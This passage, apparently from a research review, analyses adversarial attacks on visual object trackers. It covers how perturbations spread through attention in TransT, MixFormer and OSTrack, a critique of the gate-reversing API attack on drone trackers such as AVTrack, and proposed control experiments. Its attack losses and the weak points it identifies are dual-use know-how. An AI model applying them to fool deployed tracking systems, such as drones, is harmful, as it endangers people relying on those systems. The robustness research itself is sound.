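In a Siamese tracker, these scores are close to the final result, so the tracker probably follows the distractor, which now leads by 0.5. But the template's features stay as the network computed them from the first frame. The damage is also local at the fusion step. SiamFC's template grid has 6 × 6 cells, so one altered cell of the search grid affects at most 36 of the 289 scores.

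Attention turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the patches' content.

| | Target | Distractor | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean weights | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Attacked scores | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Attacked weights | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The template patch takes in mostly target content on clean video but mostly distractor content under attack. The next layer then compares the search region with this altered template.

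TransT has some protection against this, because its cross-attention adds the new content to the old vector instead of replacing it, as Chen and colleagues specify. Suppose target content is the vector (1, 0), distractor content is (0, 1), background content is (0, 0), and the template patch starts as (1, 0). After one layer, it is (1.87, 0.12) on clean video and (1.37, 0.61) under attack, so it still resembles the target more. If the attack produces the same weights in every layer, the patch reaches (2.48, 2.44) after TransT's four fusion layers, and a fifth would tip it towards the distractor. (The example leaves out the learned projections and the feed-forward step.)

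The effect of the shift on attention depends heavily on the initial margin. If the clean scores are 10, 2 and 0, the target's weight is above 0.999, and the same shift lowers it only to 0.996. Attention therefore reduces a disturbance when one patch dominates and amplifies it when two are close. Correlation passes on the same shift in both cases.

More layers also give the network more chances to correct a mistake. In a clip of similar-looking ants, Chen and colleagues found that TransT's self-attention had reduced its focus on the distractors by the second fusion layer. Cui and colleagues saw background distractors fade layer by layer in MixFormer. Both observations come from a few clean examples, and an attacker with access to the gradients can compute noise designed to counteract the correction too.

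### Where noise can travel in each tracker

The paths below are deductions from the published equations, and nobody seems to have measured them under attack.

In TransT, noise from the search region can enter the template branch at every fusion layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that by the last layers this branch mostly stores information about the target's boundary rather than the template itself. Noise that distorts the boundary could therefore end up in features that help determine the size of the box. These features don't carry over to the next frame, because fusion starts again from the first-frame template.

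MixFormer closes this path. Its template tokens (the feature vectors of the template's patches) follow

$$\text{Attention}_t=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t k_t^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_t,$$

which contains nothing from the search region. However strong the noise in the current search region is, it can't change these tokens. Cui and colleagues removed the link mainly for speed, but they also mention that distractors might do harm through it. On clean LaSOT video, the change made almost no difference, with an AUC of 68.4 before and 68.1 after.

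The protection is incomplete because MixFormer takes its extra templates from later frames. By default, it replaces one every 200 frames with the crop that has the highest confidence score. If that crop came from an attacked frame, the noise or the wrong object would become part of the template and remain until the next update. An average UAV123 video is long enough for four such updates.

MixFormer's fusion also has a weakness that TransT's cross-attention lacks. In TransT's cross-attention, each search patch divides its attention weight among template patches only, so the template always receives all of it. In a one-stream tracker such as MixFormer, each search patch divides its weight among both template and search patches. OSTrack, another one-stream tracker, has 64 template tokens and 256 search tokens at its smaller image size. If all attention scores are 0, the template gets 64/320,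 or 20 per cent, of the weight. If an attack raises the score of one search patch to 8, that patch gets 90 per cent and the template's share falls to 2 per cent. An attack on the search region can therefore leave MixFormer's template with little influence on the result, even if the template itself is unaltered.

OSTrack lets information flow both ways. With $z$ for the template and $x$ for the search region, Ye and colleagues write the output of one attention layer as

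$$A=[\,W_{zz}V_z+W_{zx}V_x\,;\;W_{xz}V_z+W_{xx}V_x\,],$$

where each $W$ holds attention weights and each $V$ holds values. The term $W_{zx}V_x$ adds search-region content to the template tokens. One altered patch can thus affect all 320 tokens in the first layer, and in the second layer the search tokens take in content from the altered template. As in TransT, this contamination ends with the frame, because OSTrack runs the original template through the network again each time.

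OSTrack's candidate elimination, which discards search tokens that look like background, is another weak point. At layers 4, 7 and 10, it ranks the tokens by the attention they receive from the template's central token and keeps the top 70 per cent. About 179 of the 256 tokens remain after the first cut, 125 after the second and 88 after the third. The network fills the empty positions with zeros before the head predicts the box. An attack that pushed target tokens out of the top 70 per cent would therefore remove them for the rest of that frame.

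That would take a large change at layer 4, where a target token would have to fall behind about 179 others. It becomes easier by layer 10, where 88 are enough. Elimination could also help the tracker by throwing out noisy background tokens before they spread. Ye and colleagues trained OSTrack with and without it, and both versions scored 71.0 on GOT-10k at the smaller image size, so attacking this pair would show which effect is larger. (Trackers that skip whole layers to save time offer attackers a similar decision to manipulate.)

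ROMTrack can carry noise into the next frame through its variation tokens. Cai and colleagues define those of frame $t$ at layer $k$ as the hybrid template (the version that mixes with the search region) from the frame before:

$$vt_{k,t}=ht_{k,t-1}.$$

The hybrid template has absorbed content from the previous search region, including any noise in it. The new frame's tokens then take in content from the variation tokens, so an attack on one frame can still affect tracking in the next, even if that next frame is clean.

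The equations also limit how long this effect lasts. Layer $k+1$ uses what layer $k$ produced in the previous frame, so old noise can only move up through the network. ROMTrack's backbone has 12 layers, so noise in a single frame can affect at most the next 11 frames by this route. The version of the template that never mixes with the search region stays clean, which may weaken the effect further. In practice, a misplaced box is probably a more serious source of persistent error.

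If contamination of the template were the main danger, MixFormer should resist attacks best. It was the most resistant of the three transformers under the IoU attack in the reproducibility study, but most of its lead over TransT disappeared when a second group repeated the test. CSA is a poor test of this idea because it also adds noise to the template, which MixFormer's one-way attention does not remove. Under Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues' ABBG attack, MixFormer had the lowest score of the three trackers tested. These results don't show that the one-way design helps, though it may still help a little.

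### Evidence from image classification

Researchers have compared attention with convolution under more equal conditions in image classification. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a paper on how transformers fail, notes that many early claims that transformers are more robust came from unfair comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Comparisons of transformer trackers with Siamese trackers have the same problem.

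According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues (2021) removed most of this imbalance by giving a transformer (DeiT-S) and a CNN of similar capacity (ResNet-50) the same training settings and data augmentation. The two models were about equally resistant to attacks, including standard gradient attacks and visible texture patches. The transformer still did better on images unlike its training data, such as corrupted or restyled photographs, and Bai and colleagues linked this advantage to self-attention through ablations.

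Later work supports the view that attention has no built-in advantage against attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Mo and colleagues (2022), who found that transformers with standard training don't necessarily beat CNNs under attack, and Dingeto and Kim (2024), who made vision transformers more robust than CNNs by adding a regularisation method. Training can therefore change which architecture appears more robust. The paper notes that these studies mostly compare performance and don't analyse the role of attention in adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked images.

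Robustness also depends on the type of disturbance. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that vision transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attack alters the phase of an image's frequency components. But on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, vision transformers reach 28.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 6.5 per cent for comparable CNNs.

The most useful lesson from this work for trackers is that a comparison of trained models can't isolate the effect of attention unless the models were trained the same way. The findings themselves carry over less well. A classifier processes one image and has no fusion step, so its results are more relevant to OSTrack's backbone than to cross-attention between two crops. A classifier's mistake also affects only that image, whereas a tracker's mistake moves the next crop. The advantage on unusual images doesn't clearly appear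 in tracking either, where random noise hurt TransT more than SiamRPN++ on some benchmarks and less on others.

TransT may not respond to stronger noise differently from transformer classifiers. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues contrast TransT, whose results changed little when the perturbation budget grew, with the transformer classifiers that Shao and colleagues (2022) attacked. But the TransT experiment kept the step size fixed, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

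Studies of transfer attacks between transformer and CNN classifiers offer a closer parallel. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) were among the first to test such attacks. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes transfer as difficult in both directions, though it also mentions a newer type of attack that works on both families. This difficulty is consistent with the small drops that CSA, trained on SiamRPN++, causes in MixFormer and ROMTrack. It explains TransT's results less well, because TransT has a ResNet backbone and because changing only the backbone of a Siamese tracker can weaken transfer about as much.

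### Evidence from object detection

DETR, an object detector, is a closer analogue of TransT than a classifier is. It puts attention layers on top of a ResNet and outputs a set of boxes, and Chen and colleagues name it as an inspiration for TransT. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR with several white-box methods. Their strongest standard attack was PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps. With each pixel changed by at most 10 out of 255, it lowered the basic version's average precision on the COCO dataset from 0.420 to 0.070.

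Attention on top of a CNN evidently doesn't stop a white-box attack. The experiment can't show whether attention makes a detector more vulnerable, because the researchers didn't run the same white-box attacks on a CNN detector. They used one, Faster R-CNN, only to test transfer. With PGD noise made for the basic DETR on COCO, the other DETR versions lost 106 to 109 per cent as much precision as the basic DETR did, and Faster R-CNN lost 55 per cent as much.

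On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, Faster R-CNN's absolute drop in precision was 78 per cent as large as DETR's. This makes transfer look much stronger, partly because Faster R-CNN had a higher clean score, 0.553 compared with DETR's 0.378. Faster R-CNN lost about 47 per cent of its clean precision, and DETR lost 88 per cent.

The noise transferred better to DETR versions with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone than to Faster R-CNN, even though Faster R-CNN has a ResNet-50 backbone like the basic DETR. In this case, the layers above the backbone seem to matter more for transfer than the backbone's depth. TransT's attention layers might likewise help it resist noise made on SiamRPN++. However, DETR and Faster R-CNN differ in much more than attention, and weak transfer doesn't protect a model from an attacker who has that model's gradients.

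Nazeri and colleagues also looked at DETR's self-attention maps. On a clean image, the map highlighted the whole object, and under attack the highlighted area shrank. They conclude that attention doesn't provide sufficient protection, and the precision scores support this. The maps alone don't show that the weakness is in the attention layers, because the noise passes through the ResNet first and attention might have correctly processed features that were already damaged.

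Lovisotto and colleagues (2022) make a more specific case against attention. According to Nazeri and colleagues, they show that a carefully designed patch can exploit the global reach of dot-product attention and severely degrade DETR. The earlier example, in which one search patch takes 90 per cent of the weight, shows how this could happen. A visible patch can also change features much more than faint noise can, which makes such high attention scores easier to reach. Nazeri and colleagues object that the study did not test other versions of DETR or transfer, and that visible patches are less practical for attackers.

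This weakness could plausibly carry over to trackers, especially one-stream designs in which the template and search region share one softmax. Most attacks on trackers don't test it because they spread faint noise over the whole crop. The umbrella attack on person-following drones comes closest to testing it, but didn't consistently fool MixFormer more easily than SiamRPN.

### An experiment that would isolate fusion

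Cui and colleagues have already designed most of the trackers such an experiment needs. In an ablation, they built five versions of MixFormer, each with 21 attention blocks, and varied how many blocks mixed the two crops. In the other blocks, each crop attended only to itself.

| Blocks that mix the crops | Parameters (millions) | Clean LaSOT AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.57 | 65.8 |
| 6 | 35.67 | 66.2 |
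| 11 | 35.77 | 67.4 |
| 16 | 35.87 | 68.1 |
| 21 | 35.97 | 68.4 |

The five versions have the same type of head and nearly the same size, and their clean scores are within 2.6 points of one another. In the same ablation, a version with TransT's fusion layers on top of a self-attention backbone scored 66.9, which would allow a fairly close comparison of one-stream and two-stream fusion. The only missing version is one that uses correlation with the same backbone, head and training.

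All of these trackers output one box from the same type of head, so the same white-box attack, with a loss on that box, could be applied equally to all of them. The attack should limit the total change to each pixel and try several step sizes and random starts on every version. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control. Each version should be trained several times, because a gap like the 0.3 points between 16 and 21 mixing blocks could be due to chance.

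The first test should use single frames, with every search region centred on the true target, and later tests could use full videos. Single frames would show how fusion responds to noise before the tracking loop magnifies the error. If stronger cross-attention protects trackers, the relative drop in performance should shrink steadily as the number of mixing blocks rises from 1 to 21. If the drop grows, attention-based fusion removes robustness. If it stays flat, the differences between published trackers probably have another cause.

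Researchers could also test the template path directly by running a two-way version of MixFormer on an attacked frame and replacing its template tokens, layer by layer, with those from the clean frame. If the box returned to the target, noise in the template tokens would be the cause of the failure. If it didn't, noise in the search tokens would be enough to mislead the tracker, and one-way attention could offer little protection.

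## Transformer trackers that skip layers

Some newer transformer trackers run only some of their transformer blocks on each frame, and the number varies from frame to frame. They do this because a full Vision Transformer is slow on the limited computing hardware that drones carry. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Shaofeng Liang and colleagues, August 2026) argues that skipping blocks opens a new way to attack these trackers. The study tested three of them: AVTrack (2024), SGLATrack (2025) and LGTrack (2026).

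### How a gate decides

AVTrack, introduced in *Learning Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking* (2024), is a one-stream tracker with a head like OSTrack's. Its first blocks always run. Each later block $i$ has a gate, which computes

$$p_i=\sigma\big(L_i(r_{i-1})\big)$$

and runs the block only if $p_i>\beta$. Here $r_{i-1}$ is a small part of the features leaving the previous block, $L_i$ is a linear layer that turns it into one raw score, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\beta$ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1. With $\beta$ = 0.6, a raw score of 0.45 gives a probability of 0.61 and the block runs. A raw score of 0.35 gives 0.59, and the features skip the block and go unchanged to the next one. A penalty during training keeps the average probability near a chosen value, because otherwise the network could simply leave every block on.

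*Layer-Guided UAV Tracking* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents LGTrack, which always runs the first eight of its twelve blocks and then uses a small network to pick one of the last four. According to Zhou and colleagues, SGLATrack also keeps a single deep block. LGTrack picks the block with the highest probability, so it has no on/off gates or fixed threshold.

### Noise trained to reverse the gates

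The attack, Adversarial Path-Inversion (API), uses a generator network that takes the clean search region and a learned noise pattern and returns the noise to add. Training the generator requires the victim's gradients, but afterwards the attack needs just one pass per frame, like CSA. The noise changes each pixel by at most 2.5 per cent of the range, about 6 units out of 255.

The path loss is what sets API apart from earlier attacks on trackers. For $K$ gates and $T$ frames (nine in training), it is

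$$\mathcal{L}_{path}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_{t,k}\,l^{adv}_{t,k},\qquad \eta_{t,k}=\text{sgn}\big(l^{clean}_{t,k}\big),$$

where $l^{clean}$ and $l^{adv}$ are a gate's raw scores on the clean and attacked input. Minimising the loss pushes each score towards the opposite sign. Here is one frame with three gates:

| Gate | Clean raw score | $\eta$ | Attacked raw score | $\eta\,l^{adv}$ |
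|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | +1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −1.5 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Without noise, the loss is (2.0 + 0.8 + 1.5)/3 = 1.43. Under attack, it falls to −2.2/3 = −0.73, and with $\beta$ = 0.6 all three gate decisions change.

The loss only roughly approximates the number of reversed gates. It has no lower bound, so pushing gate B alone down to −8 would give −1.5, which is lower than the loss from reversing all three. It also uses zero as the dividing line between on and off, although AVTrack's threshold is higher. A gate with a clean score of 0.2 has a probability of 0.55, so at $\beta$ = 0.6 its block is already off. The loss treats the block as on, so minimizing it pushes the score further down and leaves the block off.

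API combines the path loss with an ordinary attack on features and output, which uses three more losses. The feature loss lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked search tokens, the response loss flattens the map of target scores, and the reconstruction loss keeps the attacked image close to the clean one.

### Damage and speed

Liang and colleagues retrained or adapted the older attacks for AVTrack. The table shows precision and success, in percent, on DTB70, a set of 70 drone videos.

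| Attack on AVTrack | Precision | Success | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Random noise | 82.3 | 61.8 | not given |
| CSA | 71.2 | 47.6 | 17.0 |
| RTAA | 19.0 | 12.4 | 4.6 |
| API | 16.1 | 8.2 | 62.5 |

RTAA comes within three points of API's precision here, although it ignores the gates. API's lead is larger on the other five benchmarks, between 4 and 18 points, and it had the tighter noise limit (2.5 per cent against 3.1). Averaged over all six, AVTrack's precision is 83.5 on clean video, 26.7 under RTAA and 15.9 under API. (AVTrack outputs a single box, so RTAA presumably took its candidates from the maps inside the tracker's head.)

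API's clearest advantage over RTAA is speed. When the speeds are converted to time per frame, API adds about 3 milliseconds to the tracker's 13, while RTAA adds about 205. A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so only API could keep up with live video. The other speeds in the study are harder to trust. UAP, which in its original form adds one precomputed pattern to every image, runs at only 11.4 frames per second, although adding a stored pattern should take almost no time. API may also change how many blocks AVTrack runs, and the measured speed combines that effect with the time the generator takes.

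On DTB70, API lowered the precision of the other two trackers by very different amounts, SGLATrack's from 84.4 to 11.1 and LGTrack's from 84.0 to 47.7. Liang and colleagues attribute LGTrack's smaller loss to a stronger baseline and to its having fewer blocks open to manipulation. The baseline can't explain much, since the clean scores are within half a point of each other. The number of blocks is a better explanation, but SGLATrack also picks one deep block, and it lost more than AVTrack. LGTrack also differs in that Zhou and colleagues trained it on partly masked templates and added a module that reweights the features after the last block.

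LGTrack's precision fell by 36 points, even though a wrong gate choice can at worst replace one of nine blocks with another. Much of that loss probably comes from damage to the features and response map rather than from the gates.

### The infinite Lipschitz constant

The study backs its attack with a mathematical argument. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Let $x_0$ be an input exactly on a gate's threshold, and let $D$ be the distance between the outputs with and without the block. Two inputs at a distance $\epsilon$ on either side of $x_0$ are $2\epsilon$ apart, while their outputs remain about $D$ apart, so

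$$L(x_0)\;\ge\;\lim_{\epsilon\to0^{+}}\frac{D}{2\epsilon}=\infty.$$

With $D$ = 1, the ratio is 50 at $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and 5,000 at $\epsilon$ = 0.0001. The derivation is correct as long as $D$ is above zero, but it applies only to inputs on the threshold. At $\beta$ = 0.6, the threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0.41. A raw score of 2.0 would have to fall by about 1.6 before the output jumps, and the noise needed for that depends on the smooth part of the network before the gate. Liang and colleagues do not report how far the raw scores of ordinary frames are from the threshold.

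The jump may also do little harm where it does occur. AVTrack's gates were trained to skip blocks that the tracker does not need, and removing the gates raised precision on the VisDrone2018 benchmark only from 86.0 to 86.7.

Trackers without gates have the same kind of discontinuity, which is a problem for the theory. SiamRPN, OSTrack and ROMTrack all select the candidate with the highest score, so the output box jumps when two distant candidates tie for the highest score, and the Lipschitz constant is infinite there too. OSTrack's candidate elimination adds further jumps. An infinite Lipschitz constant somewhere in the input space therefore can't distinguish adaptive trackers from the rest.

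Random noise lowered AVTrack's precision by 1.1 to 5.8 points across the six benchmarks, which suggests that clean frames are not so close to a harmful discontinuity that any disturbance triggers it. Noise computed to mislead the tracker has much more effect for its size. Suppose a score adds up $n$ pixel values with equal weights. If every value changes by the same amount in the same direction, the score moves about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as it does when the directions are random. A 256 × 256 colour crop has 196,608 values, so the factor is about 443. This holds for smooth functions too, so a small, well-chosen perturbation can have a large effect without a discontinuity.

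### Measured reversals and swapped routes

Measurements of the gates show more convincingly than the theorem that API works as designed. On DTB70, API reversed 4 per cent of gate decisions in blocks 2 to 4, 62 per cent in blocks 5 to 7 and 89 per cent in blocks 8 to 11. At least six gates changed at once in more than 90 per cent of frames.

The pattern fits a gradual build-up of distortion better than gates that flip at slight changes in their input. The first gates mostly keep their original decisions, and the later ones reverse after the noise has passed through several blocks. Liang and colleagues also attribute the deep reversals to accumulated distortion of the features. By that point the features may have changed so much that a smooth gate would produce a different output too. The study does not report reversal rates for RTAA or random noise, which would show whether reversals are specific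 to API or occur with any successful attack.

In the supplement, the group separated the effect of the noise from the effect of the routes (the sets of blocks that run) by recording the gate decisions on clean and attacked video and then swapping them.

| Images | Gate decisions | AVTrack success on DTB70 |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 65.0 |
| attacked | clean | 50.4 |
| clean | attacked | 37.0 |
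| attacked | attacked | 8.2 |

The wrong routes alone lower the score by 28.0 points, and the noise alone lowers it by 14.6. Together they lower it by 56.8 points, which is 14.2 more than the sum of the separate drops. The third row, which has the wrong routes but no noise, is the strongest evidence in the study that routing matters. On average across the six benchmarks, restoring the clean routes recovers 81.5 per cent of the lost success score, and imposing the attacked routes on clean images reproduces 40.8 per cent of the loss.

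Liang and colleagues go too far when they read the recovery as a sign that AVTrack withstands noise in its features as long as its route stays intact. The generator learned its noise on a network whose gates could change. Holding the gates fixed turns it into a different network, one the noise was not trained for, much as in a transfer attack. An attacker who knew that the gates were fixed would train new noise for them.

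### An unstable ablation

The main ablation supports the same conclusion as the swapped routes. Removing the path loss raises AVTrack's precision under attack from 16.1 to 52.7, while removing the learned noise pattern, which is not specific to gates, raises it to 43.2.

However, API without its path loss is a weak attack by ordinary standards. RTAA reaches 19.0 without any such loss, and ICAttack, a generator-based method on which Liang and colleagues modelled parts of API, reaches 38.0 under the same noise limit. The ablation shows that API depends on its path loss, but not that an attacker has to target the gates.

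The supplement also gives reason to doubt the exact figures. One set of experiments cut the weight of each loss to a tenth or less of its usual value, and the others removed the loss entirely. All scores are AVTrack's precision on DTB70, so lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Loss | Weight reduced | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 84.8 | 52.7 |
| Feature | 41.4 | 17.5 |
| Reconstruction | 34.5 | 29.8 |
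| Response | 23.6 | 34.0 |

Removing a loss should weaken the attack more than lowering its weight, but only the response loss follows this pattern. Lowering the path weight from 2 to 0.1 makes the attack harmless, yet with no path loss at all the attack still takes more than 30 points off AVTrack's precision. The two sets of runs are not perfectly comparable, since the complete attack scores 19.6 in the first and 16.1 in the second, and most of the reduced-weight runs also used a path weight of 1. Still, the most likely explanation is that training the generator is unstable and some runs failed. The 52.7 could be partly the result of such a failed run, and the study gives no repeated runs that would settle it.

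### The control that already exists

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports attacks on a tracker that lacks adaptive routing. Without that comparison, the title's claim that efficiency made these trackers more fragile remains unproven. AVTrack's performance might have dropped just as much with every block switched on.

Suitable pairs exist, at least on clean video. The AVTrack paper reports results for three versions of AVTrack and three other trackers, each trained with and without gates. Zhou and colleagues removed the block selection from LGTrack. The first six rows below are for VisDrone2018, and the last is for UAVDT, another drone benchmark.

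| Tracker | Precision, all blocks | Precision, skipping blocks | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVTrack-DeiT | 86.7 | 86.0 | 14% |
| AVTrack-ViT | 87.1 | 86.4 | 26% |
| AVTrack-EVA | 84.3 | 83.4 | 21% |
| ARTrack | 79.9 | 79.3 | 22% |
| DropTrack | 83.1 | 82.7 | 21% |
| GRM | 84.1 | 83.7 | 18% |
| LGTrack | 83.4 | 82.5 | 18% |

Within each pair, clean precision differs by less than a point. Running RTAA on both members under the same noise limit would show what skipping blocks adds to their fragility. If both fell equally far, the gates would give the attacker a quick method, which matters on a live drone, without making the tracker any easier to break. A version with soft gates would test the theory directly. It would run every block and blend its output with the input according to $p_i$, which removes the jump. (It would also give up the time saved, so soft gates make a better experiment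 than a defence.)

The study does not attack any Siamese trackers either. *Learning Adaptive and View-Invariant Vision Transformer for Real-Time UAV Tracking* reports a clean precision of 79.9 for SiamRPN++ on DTB70, close enough to AVTrack's 84.3 for a useful comparison, but nobody has tested both under the same attack. Separate studies are a weak substitute, as the results for Ad²Attack show. Fu, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Ad2Attack* that it dramatically reduces the performance of leading Siamese trackers, but in tests by Liang and colleagues it lowered AVTrack's precision on DTB70 only from 84.3 to 71.9. AVTrack may be more robust to the attack, or the attack may have suited the trackers it was designed for.

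RTAA's effects on UAV123 can also be compared across studies. The attack cut AVTrack's success score by 69 per cent. In the 2024 tests by Jia and colleagues, it cut TransT's score by 75 per cent and SiamRPN++'s by 93 per cent, and neither of those trackers skips layers. The noise limits were similar, at 8 and 10 units, but RTAA's strength has varied widely between research groups. The figures don't suggest that gates made AVTrack unusually fragile, but they can't rule it out, because AVTrack also has a much smaller backbone than TransT, which could have made it more or less robust.
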